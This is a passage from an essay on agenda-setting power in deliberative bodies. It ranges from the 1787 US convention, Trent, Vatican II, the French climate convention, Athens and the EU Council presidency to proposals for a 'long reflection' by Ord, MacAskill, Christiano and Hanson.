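| Senate | The lower house picks members from names put forward by state legislatures | State legislatures elect members, and every state has an equal vote |
| Executive | The national legislature elects it | Special electors choose a president, or the House does, voting by state, if nobody has a majority |
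| Review of new laws | A council of the executive and some judges | A presidential veto |
| State laws | The national legislature can strike them down | No such power, but national law is supreme |

Much of this looks like anticipation of the other delegates' views. The Virginians thought state legislatures incompetent and unjust, and Riker finds that most other delegates agreed. He counts only four of the 55 as wholehearted defenders of state governments, and three of those four were absent for most of the summer. Rakove (2026), in *The Invention of American Constitutionalism*, likewise traces the framers' agenda to hard lessons from governing the states after 1776. Where delegates strongly disagreed with the plan, they changed it. The small states won equal votes in the Senate by five states to four, with one divided, although Madison and most of the convention's leading thinkers opposed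 it.

However, Riker counts as supporters of a stronger union some delegates who came to support one only during the summer. Some of the agreement may therefore have resulted from spending weeks on the Virginians' text. We also do not know what the convention would have done with the uncontested parts if someone else had brought a finished draft.

### How the convention chose a way to elect the president

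The delegates adopted election of the president by the legislature three times before they abandoned it. The states supported it by eight to two in June, but in September they voted eight to two against returning to it and nine to two for the electoral college. Riker attributes the reversal largely to heresthetics, his term for the art of structuring a choice so that other people willingly accept the result one wants. The main opponents of legislative election, Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania, wanted a president independent of the legislature.

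On 17 July the draft provided for a single presidential term of seven years. The delegates would normally have voted on the length of the term before the ban on a second term, but William Houstoun of Georgia persuaded them to postpone the vote on length, and they removed the ban by six states to four. James McClurg of Virginia next proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", in effect for life. The proposal lost by six states to four, but it alarmed delegates who feared both a monarch and a president who would scheme with the legislature for re-election.

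Riker thinks the delegates would almost certainly have kept the ban if they had agreed on a long term first. If so, reversing the order of the two questions changed the outcome, though the delegates restored the ban nine days later. Madison wrote beside the record of McClurg's motion that a number of its supporters probably wanted mainly to frighten those who favoured legislative election. Riker infers that at least six delegates voted against their real preferences. He suspects that Morris planned the whole sequence, but admits that nobody can verify this.

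Riker also argues that the votes revealed a majority cycle. In July, election by the legislature beat election by special electors. In August, a joint ballot of both houses beat separate votes in each house, and a vote on electors then ended in a tie. These votes don't form a full cycle, because nothing had beaten the joint ballot. The July result was also unstable, since electors had won by six to three on 19 July before losing by seven to four on 24 July, and attendance kept changing.

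The deadlocked question went to a committee with one member from each of the eleven states present. Riker counts at least seven as sympathetic to Morris's side. The committee wrote a new package with something for nearly everyone. Small states gained extra weight among the electors, distant states did not have to send electors to the capital, and each state legislature could let its people choose the electors. If no candidate had a majority, the Senate would decide. Some delegates expected this to happen 19 times out of 20, and others hardly ever. Riker notes that most people expected whatever would benefit them.

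The committee probably changed the outcome more than the people who wrote the first draft did, at least on this question. But it did so by inventing an option that most states preferred, and the full convention could still amend it, as the delegates did when they moved the final decision from the Senate to the House. In a long reflection, too, the power to write a compromise once everyone is tired of a deadlock could matter more than the power to make the first proposal.

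### Trent and the right to propose

The Council of Trent, the Catholic Church's main response to the Protestant Reformation, met in three periods between 1545 and 1563. Tanner explains in *Decrees of the Ecumenical Councils* that only Catholics took part because German Protestants rejected a council that the pope had summoned and his representatives, the legates, would chair.

The legates also controlled the topics. *Between Ecclesiology and Diplomacy* (Tubau, 2019) finds that they deferred or passed over proposals to reform the Church's government in all three periods. The popes had reason to fear an open agenda. In 1415 the Council of Constance had declared that a general council drew its authority directly from Christ and that even a pope had to obey it in matters of faith and reform. A papal envoy warned in 1561 that all the French and Germans, many Spaniards and even some Italians still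 placed the council above the pope.

A draft from January 1552 shows how much a drafter could do. The legates wrote or supervised this text on the ordination of priests, which included a clause calling the pope the Church's single supreme head on earth, through whom it distributed all its offices. Francisco de Vargas, a Spanish lawyer who advised the emperor's ambassador, thought the clause would in effect place the pope above the council without a vote. He wrote that nobody had noticed until he warned them. An archbishop on the drafting subcommittee protested, and several Spanish bishops supported him, but the next version kept the substance of the clause. The council never voted on it, because envoys from Saxony asked the council to wait for Protestant theologians and it broke up in April.

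This is good evidence that the legates tried to use the agenda to settle a disputed question indirectly, but it does not show that most bishops disagreed with them. Vargas was also a partisan, and his own side managed the agenda where it could. The emperor, Charles V, told his ambassador to get the least important matters scheduled first. In 1563, at the pope's request, Vargas published a treatise that contradicted his earlier position on where bishops got their power. Still, he observed after the council ended that the legates had never dared to propose the pope's supremacy openly. They would have had less need to hide the question in a text about priests if they had been sure of winning.

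When the Council of Trent reopened in 1562, its first decree said that it would deal with suitable matters, "the legates and presidents proposing". Some Spaniards objected that the legates had no such right. Late in 1563, in a decree reproduced in *The Council of Trent*, the bishops declared that they had not meant these words to change the usual procedure of general councils. This protected the agenda of a future council, but the bishops had only one session left and could do little with their own.

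### The Second Vatican Council

The bishops at the Second Vatican Council, which opened in October 1962, challenged the organisers much earlier. Over the previous two years, ten preparatory commissions had written texts for the bishops to discuss and approve, according to the magazine Commonweal. The council's rules date from the same period.

On 13 October, the first working day, the bishops had to elect 160 members of ten new commissions, which would revise the texts. Their ballots came with a list of everyone who had served on the preparatory commissions. *The Elections to the Conciliar Commissions* (Komonchak, 1999) recounts how Cardinal Liénart of Lille said that the bishops did not know one another well enough to choose, and asked for time so that the national bishops' conferences could suggest names. Cardinal Frings of Cologne supported him, the bishops applauded, and the presidents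 postponed the vote until the following Tuesday. By one account the session lasted fourteen minutes.

The day's agenda included no discussion. Liénart later wrote that the presiding cardinal refused him permission to speak, but that he spoke anyway. He also said he had planned nothing. But other accounts describe an archbishop drafting the request with colleagues the night before, and a bishop recalled that a dozen others were ready to stand one after another and repeat it. Opposition had been growing for months. *Determining the Agenda* describes Archbishop Hurley and Cardinals Suenens and Frings discussing in May how to cut and reorder the prepared material.

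Over the weekend the bishops drew up about 34 lists. A coalition, mainly from northern and central Europe, proposed 112 names from all over the world, and more than 70 per cent of them won seats. The Italian bishops proposed 62 names, 47 of them Italian, but only 19 Italians were elected.

It is less clear how much the delay changed the commissions. The theologian Yves Congar, in *My Journal of the Council, Part VIII*, thought that without it many bishops would probably have copied much of the official list, bringing back the people who had written the unpopular drafts. Yet almost 60 per cent of those elected after the delay had served on a preparatory commission. Komonchak therefore questions whether the drama was justified, though he adds that the views of those elected matter more than their previous posts. There is no good evidence of a plot to fix the election. The council's secretary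 general had suggested in January that bishops' conferences propose candidates, but nothing came of it. The organisers seem to have expected a routine vote and misjudged the bishops.

The bishops objected to only part of the agenda. *Abandon the shocking luxury of temples* reports that the presidents, including Liénart and Frings, chose to start with the draft on worship because they thought it was the best of the seven available and among the least controversial.

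The draft on the sources of revelation caused far more trouble. It treated scripture and church tradition as two separate sources, and critics disliked this emphasis on a difference with Protestants. According to *Debate on De fontibus*, the draft's defenders argued that the council should not undo the work of so many learned men. On 20 November 1962 the bishops voted on whether to set the draft aside. Time's *Pope John XXIII's New Pentecost* reports that 1,368 voted to do so, a clear majority but less than the required two-thirds.

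This is stronger evidence of agenda power than the election, because it does not depend on guessing what the bishops wanted. *The Council That Might Have Been* (2012) reports that 61 per cent voted to set the draft aside. Because the motion was worded that way, the draft's opponents needed two-thirds. If the presidents had asked whether to continue with the draft under the same rule, its supporters would have needed two-thirds, and they had less than 40 per cent. The wording made the prepared text the default, so a minority could keep it.

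Pope John XXIII then stopped the debate and gave the draft to a new commission that included its critics. According to *Jocism inspires and dominates the Council*, Bishop Ancel made a similar proposal during the deadlock, suggesting that the pope add experts from the opposing school to write a new text. The bishops never voted on several of the other prepared drafts, because those drafts no longer seemed to fit the pope's opening address.

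### Why the bishops succeeded in 1962

The bishops in 1962 could elect most of the people who would revise the drafts, whereas at Trent the legates wrote or supervised the drafts. The 1962 bishops also belonged to national conferences that could agree on rival candidates within a weekend. The two cardinals who spoke up were hard to ignore because they were sitting at the presidents' table. These advantages explain the postponed election fairly well.

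The bishops at Vatican II needed the pope's support as well as their own efforts to take back their agenda. In November 1962 they had organised, argued and won a majority, but had still lost under the rules. They were saved because the pope, as convener, agreed with them. At Trent, the convener was a pope who feared that the council would reduce his power, and the legates acted for him.

A long reflection could have a less sympathetic convener, so its members should not have to depend on the convener's goodwill. The simplest safeguard is a rule that a draft needs majority support to remain the basis of discussion, however the question is worded. Members also need the right to replace the people who write the drafts, and enough contact with one another to find replacements. These rules are compatible with a high threshold for irreversible decisions, such as Ord suggests, as long as that threshold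 does not also apply to rejecting the first draft.

### The French climate convention

Citizens' assemblies are newer and usually more tightly organised. Their members are ordinary people, selected largely at random, who meet for a limited time with professional help. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had about 150 members, met from October 2019 to June 2020 and cost €6.7 million. Thirty social scientists observed it, and *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports what they saw.

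The prime minister wrote the remit, which was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He also named the two chairs of a governance committee, and they chose 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Two more seats rotated among the citizens. The committee set the agenda, chose most of the outside experts and wrote the voting rules.

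The committee divided the work among five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. It assigned citizens to them at random, so it could not pack a group with people who shared its views, which the designer did in Plott and Merlob's experiment. But the choice of topics still mattered. All five concerned energy demand, and Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention left supply largely unaddressed, including the role of nuclear power. The committee gave no group the job of studying supply, so the citizens could hardly produce a considered view on it.

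The observers also criticised the selection of experts. The organisers did not always explain why they had invited someone or distinguish academics from campaigners, and they ignored several of the citizens' own requests. Speakers usually took turns and had no chance to challenge one another's evidence. At the last regular session, 65 citizens named the sources that had most influenced their opinions. Ninety-two per cent named outside experts, 74 per cent named the convention's technical advisers and 72 per cent named the organisers' documents. The citizens made almost no use of the roughly 3,400 contributions from the public.

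A second question was who had proposed measures that the citizens had not thought of themselves. Of the 63 who replied, 27 named outside experts, 16 the technical and legal advisers, 10 the facilitators who led the discussions, and 7 the governance committee. These answers suggest that most of the organisers' influence was indirect, through their choice of experts and subjects. The answers probably understate that influence, since people do not always remember where an idea came from and cannot report a proposal they never heard.

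### Where the citizens overruled the organisers

The organisers had planned a special group to discuss the carbon tax, a sensitive subject because a proposed increase had helped set off the Yellow Vest protests in 2018. During the second session, a few citizens angrily interrupted a panel of economists and said they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The subject never returned to the agenda. Giraudet and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence of the citizens' independence, but the people who interrupted did not necessarily speak for the rest. At the first session, 72 of 136 citizens who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax. By the end, 57 per cent of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. A small group may have changed the outcome by removing a question before the others could consider it properly.

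The citizens also resisted the organisers over referendums. Prominent members of the steering bodies encouraged them to put their proposals to the public, but 60 to 80 per cent voted against holding referendums on the technical measures. Some feared that the public would be less well informed than they were, and others did not want to campaign.

They had more control over the form of the final votes. The citizens voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks, and learned the rules only a few hours beforehand. Many complained that they could not reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. They approved 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 per cent support. Giraudet and colleagues think the blocks raised approval. They also point to growing trust between the groups, which mattered because each citizen had helped draft only about a fifth of the measures. An earlier version of their study,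 *Deliberating on Climate Action*, adds that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent.

Some of the results might have been similar with different organisers. In surveys of the general population, who had not attended the convention's briefings, more than 65 per cent supported each of the measures proposed for a referendum. Several proposals, such as a lower motorway speed limit and a new crime of destroying ecosystems, were far from what most experts had suggested or went beyond the remit. But detailed measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies had significant framing effects but did not take away the citizens' freedom of choice. That seems fair for the measures the citizens discussed, but it tells us less about energy supply, where the organisers' influence lay in what the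 citizens did not discuss.

### Who should write the remit

There is still no standard answer to who should write an assembly's remit. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Who decides the remit for a deliberative process?* (2026) treats this as a choice that can vary between processes. The cases above suggest that a remit constrains a sitting assembly less than it appears to. The delegates in Philadelphia replaced the Articles they had come to revise, and the French citizens proposed constitutional changes that nobody had asked for.

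But the person who wrote the remit may regain control afterwards. President Macron had promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149, and his government rewrote many of the others before sending them to parliament. The government estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target. When the citizens met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response average marks of about 3 out of 10. Giraudet and colleagues recommend that governments say clearly in advance how they will respond to an assembly's proposals.

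In a long reflection, this commitment would also have to cover the remit. If members could add questions but the convener could ignore the answers, the original remit would still determine which conclusions had any effect. An assembly could instead revise the remit in its first sessions, before hearing from any experts, and the convener could agree beforehand to be bound by the revised version.

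## Agenda setters chosen by lot or rotation in practice

Popes, prime ministers and committees appointed the agenda setters at Trent, the Second Vatican Council and the French climate convention. Some other institutions have chosen theirs by lot or rotation. Classical Athens did so for about two centuries, the European Union does so now, and a small Belgian region began doing so in 2019.

### The Athenian Council

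Any male citizen could speak and vote in the Athenian Assembly, but a Council of 500 prepared its business. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, in the fourth century BC a lottery chose the councillors each year, fifty from each of the city's ten tribes. A citizen could serve at most twice in his life.

Each tribe's fifty councillors presided for a tenth of the year, 35 or 36 days, in an order decided by another lottery. During their turn they convened the Council every day except holidays and the Assembly four times, and they drew up the agenda. According to Aristotle, their chairman was chosen by lot and served for one night and one day. He kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries and records, and nobody could hold the post twice. The year had 354 days, so about seven in ten councillors would serve as chairman.

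The fifty who wrote the programme did not run the meeting. As each meeting assembled, the day's chairman drew nine councillors by lot, one from each of the other tribes, and one of them took charge. The nine put each subject to the meeting and judged the votes. Anyone hoping to bribe or frighten the person in charge could not know whom to approach until that day.

The Council's main power was over which subjects came up. As Aristotle explains, the Assembly could not vote on a matter unless the Council had prepared it and the presiding fifty had listed it. Once a subject was on the list, the Assembly could accept the Council's recommendation, amend it, reject it or adopt a different proposal from the floor. It could also order the Council to bring a subject forward. The law also required the Assembly, once in each tribe's turn, to vote on whether officials were doing their jobs properly and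 to discuss the grain supply and defence, so no group of fifty could keep those subjects off the agenda for long.

Historians generally conclude that Athens's leaders were the citizens who spoke regularly in the Assembly and the elected generals, rather than the Council. Athenians could re-elect generals without limit, and they elected Pericles, the best-known of them, year after year. A chair with a day's authority could do little against a determined majority. In 406 BC, before the nine took over running meetings, the Assembly wanted to judge a group of generals together in a single vote, which was illegal. Socrates, one of the fifty men presiding, refused to put the motion to a vote, but his frightened colleagues gave way and the Assembly condemned the generals.

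The Athenian lottery made it almost impossible for anyone to control the agenda for long, but it did not limit the influence of persuasive speakers. If a long reflection copied Athens, its most gifted speakers would probably become its leaders, regardless of who presided.

### The rotating presidency of the EU Council

The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the member governments and shares the power to pass laws with the European Parliament. Its presidency is held by a member country and passes to another every six months. The treaties establish equal rotation but hardly mention the presidency's powers. According to *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019), most of those powers rest on lower-level rules and custom.

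The country holding the Council presidency sets the calendar, decides the order and length of discussions, and chairs nearly all meetings of ministers and officials. It maintains the single text under negotiation, suggests compromises and decides when to call a vote. It also meets governments one at a time to learn how much each would concede, and negotiates with the Parliament on the Council's behalf. Since 2009 it has not chaired meetings of foreign ministers or the European Council, where heads of government meet.

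Häge separates scheduling power, which affects how much attention a subject gets, from proposal-making power, which affects the content of the decision. The Council's handbook for presidencies allows the country holding the presidency to pursue its own priorities in the schedule but requires it to be neutral between positions. Other governments have good reason to accept this, because a bias in the schedule lasts six months and they will get their own turn, whereas a biased law could last for decades.

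The evidence for scheduling power is fairly strong. Häge studied meetings of the Council's working groups from 1995 to 2014. In most policy areas, differences between presidencies accounted for 10 to 35 per cent of the variation over time in the area's share of meetings. Some of this may reflect other events that happened to coincide with a change of chair, but case studies also suggest that chairs have this power. Finland used its 1999 presidency to establish an EU policy towards the EU's northern neighbours, after years of preparation. Britain opposed a proposed law limiting working hours and let it stall during its 1992 presidency.

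A delay of a few months can also change the content of a decision. In early 1999 Germany, then chairing the Council, abandoned an informal agreement on scrapped cars reached under the previous presidency. It delayed the formal vote until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough governments to block the deal. Häge takes this case from the political scientist Jonas Tallberg, who also found that Germany in 1999 and France in 2000 used the chair to shape major agreements on the EU's finances and treaties. Both are large countries, though, and might have done well without the chair.

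### Whether the chair moves the outcome

Because the chair rotates on a fixed calendar, a government's turn does not depend on whether it is winning arguments at the time. This helps researchers separate the power of the office from the power of the country, since they can compare the same country's success in and out of the chair.

Three studies did this with the same dataset, which covers 66 legislative proposals from around 1999 to 2001. Experts scored each government's position on each disputed issue from 0 to 100. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that holding the presidency increased a country's bargaining power only in the final stages. Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, likewise found that outcomes were closer to the position of the country that held the presidency when the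 Council adopted the law.

In *The Council Presidency*, Warntjen (2008) objected that these studies compared distances across different issues. For example, in an education programme, 100 points was the distance between no funding and €2.5 billion on one issue, and between the phrases "European Dimension of Education" and "European Education Area" on another. He therefore asked only whether each outcome was closer to a country's position than one would expect without a presidency effect.

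He made that prediction in two ways. The compromise model averages all governments' positions, weighted by their voting power and how much they care about the issue. The hard-bargaining model predicts that the government whose vote is only just needed for a change gets its way, because it has the least to lose by refusing. The sample contained 1,381 observations, each pairing one country with one of 94 issues. The table gives the estimated chance that a country would do better than predicted. Support from the European Commission, the EU's executive, also affects that chance.

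| Prediction | Commission's position | Country not in the chair | Country in the chair at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | Does not support the country | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Supports the country | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | Does not support the country | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Supports the country | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the presidency at adoption thus gave an advantage of about 15 to 23 percentage points, roughly as much as the Commission's support. Holding it earlier, when the Commission introduced the proposal or the Council reached its first agreement, had no reliable effect. The advantage at adoption is real but far short of the total control that theory predicts for a predictable first proposer who faces no amendments. In the Council, other governments can offer their own texts.

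The agreement among the three studies is limited evidence because they share most of their data. Each issue also had only one country in the chair at adoption, so Warntjen's main estimate rests on fewer than a hundred cases. A more serious problem for all three is that the effect appears at the stage whose timing the presidency can influence. A government can push through laws it likes and leave the others to its successor. Warntjen accepts that the chair may affect when the Council decides rather than what it decides. Häge adds that governments with unusual positions tend to shelve a subject during their term, which removes many of their likely defeats from the data.

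Most of the case studies in Häge's review find that the presidency has little influence on the content of laws. When Germany held it in the 1990s, for instance, it tried to change a pollution law at the last minute to suit its own standards and met fierce resistance, though parts of its text survived. The statistical studies therefore show that countries get more of what they want from laws adopted during their presidency, but not that the same laws would have turned out differently under another country's presidency.

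### A decision that cannot wait

The annual budget gives a better test because a government cannot postpone it until a more favourable year. During the period researchers have studied most closely, the Council dealt with the budget between July and December and made the final decision on foreign aid. *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov 2017) found that the EU allocated considerably more aid to countries when their former coloniser held the presidency in those months.

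Iannantuoni (2021) reproduced the result in a preliminary paper, *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*. The average increase was about 13 to 16 per cent for budgets the Council made between 1986 and 2005. A presidency in the first half of the year, when the holder had no say over the budget, made no detectable difference. That contrast is good evidence that the office itself matters.

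However, results varied widely around the average. When Iannantuoni looked at one year at a time, former French colonies received clearly more than other recipients after both French presidencies, while former British colonies received less after two of the three British ones. These differences disappeared once she controlled for factors such as the recipients' trade and income. Of the 109 former colonies, 49 had lower estimated aid after their former coloniser's presidency. Some of this variation is noise, since Italy and the Netherlands had only two former colonies each in the data. She also found that countries holding the presidency moved the aid budget towards their own wider pattern of giving, which may describe their aims better than loyalty to former colonies does.

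The same period shows that equal turns need not give equal power. For some years the EU had twelve members, so a full round took exactly six years and each country always held the chair in the same half of the year. Governments changed the order in 1993 to prevent this. Even so, between 1986 and 2005 Britain chaired the budget negotiations three times and Portugal never did. In a long reflection, a rotation could give every group equal turns but give some of them the chair only when no important decision was due.

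### What governments do with the calendar

Knowing the order in advance let Finland prepare for years. Warntjen notes that a government may also use this knowledge to hold out for a successor with closer views if it dislikes the current chair's compromise.

The Commission can also time its proposals around the rotating Council presidency, because it alone can introduce most EU laws. In *How the Commission uses the Council Presidency to maintain its influence*, van Gruisen and Crombez (2021) examined two legislative procedures. Under consultation, the Council can change the Commission's proposal only if all governments agree, so the Commission is already strong. Under codecision, the Council and Parliament can together rewrite the proposal, so the Commission gains from having a like-minded country lead the negotiations. They found that under codecision, but not consultation, countries holding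 the presidency had views much closer to the Commission's than other countries did. One would expect this pattern if the Commission waited for friendly presidencies.

It also complicates the earlier results. If proposals arrive when the chair already agrees with them, some of the presidency's apparent success is due to the Commission's timing. Warntjen allowed for the Commission's support, which should remove part of this effect. But a permanent agenda setter such as the Commission can evidently gain power when another agenda setter rotates.

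Opponents of a presiding government also prepare for its term. Hungary, which was in dispute with EU institutions over the rule of law, was due to preside in the second half of 2024. In *Expect the best, prepare for the worst*, Hernández studies how officials and other governments can act early in such a case, for instance by using joint programmes to keep a subject from dropping off the agenda for six months. Such precautions are needed because the custom of neutrality mainly restrains governments that want a reputation for fairness. A government at odds with the others may have its own idea of a successful presidency (Czina 2026).

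Since 2007, groups of three successive presidencies have worked to a common programme, which limits how much any one of them can change. This may have spread the advantage instead of removing it. *Voting Behavior in the Council of the European Union*, a study of 1,038 laws by van Gruisen, Vangerven and Crombez, found that countries were more likely to vote yes while they belonged to the current group of three, and that holding the presidency had no significant additional effect. The study attributes this mainly to the group's power over the agenda, though a country might also vote yes to make its group look successful.

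### The citizens' council in eastern Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has fewer than 80,000 people and its own parliament. In 2019 the parliament created a permanent system in which one group of citizens chooses topics and a different group makes recommendations. A Citizens' Council of 24 people picks a topic, and a lottery then selects a new citizens' assembly of up to 50 people to discuss it. The Council also decides each assembly's size and duration.

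Council members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. A lottery chooses their replacements from people who have already taken part in an assembly. Each new group fills eight of the 24 seats, too few to control the Council, and the other sixteen members can explain how it works. Citizens, political parties and the government can suggest topics, but the Council chooses. Early assemblies discussed care for older people, inclusive education and affordable housing.

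This separation limits the Council's power over conclusions. Its members can put housing on the agenda, but they do not write the housing proposals, so a member who wants a particular policy depends on other people to propose it. The Council can still leave a topic out, and its wording of a topic may influence the answer.

The parliament discusses the recommendations with the assembly's members and has to give reasons if it rejects one, but it need not adopt any. The early topics all lay within the parliament's powers, so its members could act on the advice. A council may avoid subjects on which it expects to be ignored, even when it is free to choose them. The list of chosen topics alone cannot show how often this happens.

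### The people who stay

In all three systems, the agenda changes hands too often for one person or party to control it for long. Other participants remain.

| | Who sets the agenda | Length of term | Who stays longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Fifty councillors write the programme and nine others run the meeting | 35 or 36 days for the fifty, one day for the nine | Re-elected generals and regular speakers |
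| EU Council | One government | Six months | The Council's secretariat and the Commission |
| Eastern Belgium | 24 citizens | 18 months | The parliament and a permanent secretary |

Short terms make officials more important. A small country taking the EU chair after many years away needs help from the Council's secretariat, whose staff know the files and the previous compromises. Secretariat officials have also chaired some working groups on administrative matters since 2002. In eastern Belgium, a permanent secretary employed by the parliament supports both the Citizens' Council and the assemblies. Members of the Citizens' Council, who serve for 18 months, will depend on the secretary for much of what they know about past practice.

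The influence of such staff on decisions is worrying because they are permanent, and their permanence also makes it hard to measure. Researchers can compare one presidency with the next, but a permanent secretariat has no successor to compare it with. Athens avoided part of the problem by drawing lots to choose even the clerk who kept the Assembly's decrees. According to Aristotle, the Athenians had once elected distinguished and trusted men to that post, so they may have given up some competence for equality.

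In 2009 European governments replaced the rotating chair of the European Council, which sets the EU's long-term direction, with a president who serves a two-and-a-half-year term, renewable once. Häge attributes the change partly to the need for a consistent approach over long periods. A long reflection would need far more continuity. If its chairs changed every few months for centuries, its members could come to depend entirely on archivists, researchers and AI systems to explain why earlier members had reached their conclusions. Rotating senior staff, or giving rival groups their own staff, would reduce this dependence but make the work less efficient.

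Choosing the chair after the agenda is set is a simpler remedy for the advantage of timing. The EU announces its chairs years ahead and lets them influence when a decision is ready, so governments can arrange for a subject to come up under a particular chair. The Athenians drew lots for who would run a meeting after others had written its agenda. Participants in a long reflection could likewise fix the text and date of the final vote on an irreversible decision before drawing lots for the chair, provided that the new chair could not postpone the vote.

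## Who controls the process in proposals for a long reflection

Athens, the European Union and eastern Belgium all made rules about who sets the agenda and for how long. The philosophers who propose a long reflection have written much more about its purpose than about such rules. A convener would have to decide whatever they leave open, so the gaps in their proposals give a reasonable idea of how much power the convener would have.

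Ord and MacAskill agree on an outline in which humanity makes itself safe, reflects, and then acts. Neither says who would choose the questions or judge when there has been enough reflection. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill also said that people might gradually hand moral decisions to AI systems, perhaps over a very long time. Whoever judged those systems ready would be changing who makes the decisions partway through the reflection.

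### Viatopia and the Philadelphia comparison

MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, he uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that would be like. A long reflection is one form it could take. His provisional conditions include keeping many futures possible, structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and making these arrangements hard to overturn. The last condition is in tension with the first, because someone has to decide which arrangements to protect from change.

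In a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill listed questions a viatopia would still have to settle, including how widely to spread power, whether AIs and future generations should have any, when to make the major decisions, and whether to make them by voting or by auction. These are largely the convener's decisions. MacAskill firmly favors spreading power widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and no equals to challenge them.

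The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill agreed. He admired the American convention of 1787, where about 40 people debated for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. He used "lock-out" to mean fixing in place a deliberately open-ended process, and gave the US Constitution as an example.

Procedures can lock in an advantage. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so a rule that barely passed at the Constitutional Convention is now harder to change than almost anything else in the document. Women and enslaved people, who had no delegates at the convention, also had to live under the procedures it set.

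MacAskill's other example of lock-out is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, because the first settlers might be impossible to overtake. He gave a date but no rule for extending the ban. If it lapses automatically, people who want to leave need only block an extension, but if it continues until a vote ends it, people who want to stay have the advantage.

### A convention that the leading country calls

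Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that the country leading in AI invite representatives of every country to a convention once AI reaches human level and reliably does what people intend. The representatives would have one month to write a constitution covering matters such as AI rights and the division of space. They could also adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

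In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that the United States run the process. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed a set threshold, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month and hold the convention.

This would give the convener a great deal of power. Everyone would know the deadline, which helps an agenda setter, and the convener would also control the default. If the month ended without agreement, the United States would presumably resume development with its lead intact. Other countries might accept almost any constitution to avoid that. Temporary constitutions would relieve the pressure, though each expiry date would be a new deadline.

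According to *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the process could last months if the delegates were willing to defer to AI advisers, or thousands of years if they wanted to think everything through themselves. The essay also makes a large concession about the original proposal by treating a centuries-long pause as impossible but a one-month convention as possible.

### Separating deliberation from competition

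The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested an approach that needs less central control. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021) contrasts deliberation, in which people learn, argue and work out what they want, with competition for money, votes and military advantage. Competition favours ideas that help people win, whether or not anyone would accept them on reflection. Pausing competition would prevent this, but countries would have to stop some economic development as well as war, which Christiano thinks would be hard to achieve. He would instead have AI systems compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, so that people could deliberate at their own pace and decide later how to use the resources those systems gain.

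Each person or community would choose its own questions and stop when it was ready, so there would be no common agenda to capture. But the parties would need to make some agreements early. Christiano imagines two people who would both gain by promising to respect each other before they know which of them will end up more powerful. Once they know, the more powerful one has little reason to promise anything. He suggests they could avoid finding out until they have agreed, but admits he has no real answer.

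Christiano also worries that people will use AI to commit themselves to a poor view too early, and he favours "paternalistic" limits on some binding commitments. Writing and enforcing those limits would be a convener's job even in a world without a common assembly, but he does not say who would do it.

| | Who chooses the questions | What settles disagreement | What people can reopen | When it ends |
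|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's long reflection | Left open | Convergence, or else compromise | As much as possible | Left open |
| Ord's long reflection | Left open | A lasting consensus, perhaps with a supermajority for steps that close off options | Everything except irreversible steps | No single end, and nobody named to judge each step |
| Viatopia | Left open | Preferably trade and compromise | Most decisions, but not the basic structure | Left open |
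| One-month convention | The leading country suggests topics by convening it; control of the agenda left open | Left open | A temporary constitution, after a year | After a month, or when countries stop renegotiating |
| Christiano's proposal | Each person or community | Bargaining | Anything not yet subject to a binding commitment | When each party is ready |

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a body powerful enough to run a long reflection would be too powerful. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues against the whole proposal. His main argument, reproduced in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that people in different places often make similar small choices, which within a few decades add up to changes that nobody decided on as a whole and that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries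 would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

He also expects the reflection to change what people value. After centuries in which society allowed only the changes that philosophical discussion required, many people would come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection took a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

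One reader of the forum post replied that a reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as truth-seeking guided its long-term direction and nobody did anything impossible to reverse. Another answered that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if difficulty doesn't matter. Even under a narrow ban on irreversible changes, someone would have to decide how hard a change must be to reverse before the ban covers it.

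Hanson's worry about the ending applies even without a world government. If ending the reflection takes two-thirds of the votes, just over a third of the participants can prolong it indefinitely. If the reflection lapses unless two-thirds vote to renew it, just over a third can end it. A simple majority rule gives neither minority this power, but it would let a temporary majority send out ships that nobody could call back. The convener has to choose one of these rules. Participants who grew up in the reflection would then be voting on whether to end the only society they knew.

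### The liberal objection

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future. They think the long reflection and viatopia sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice.

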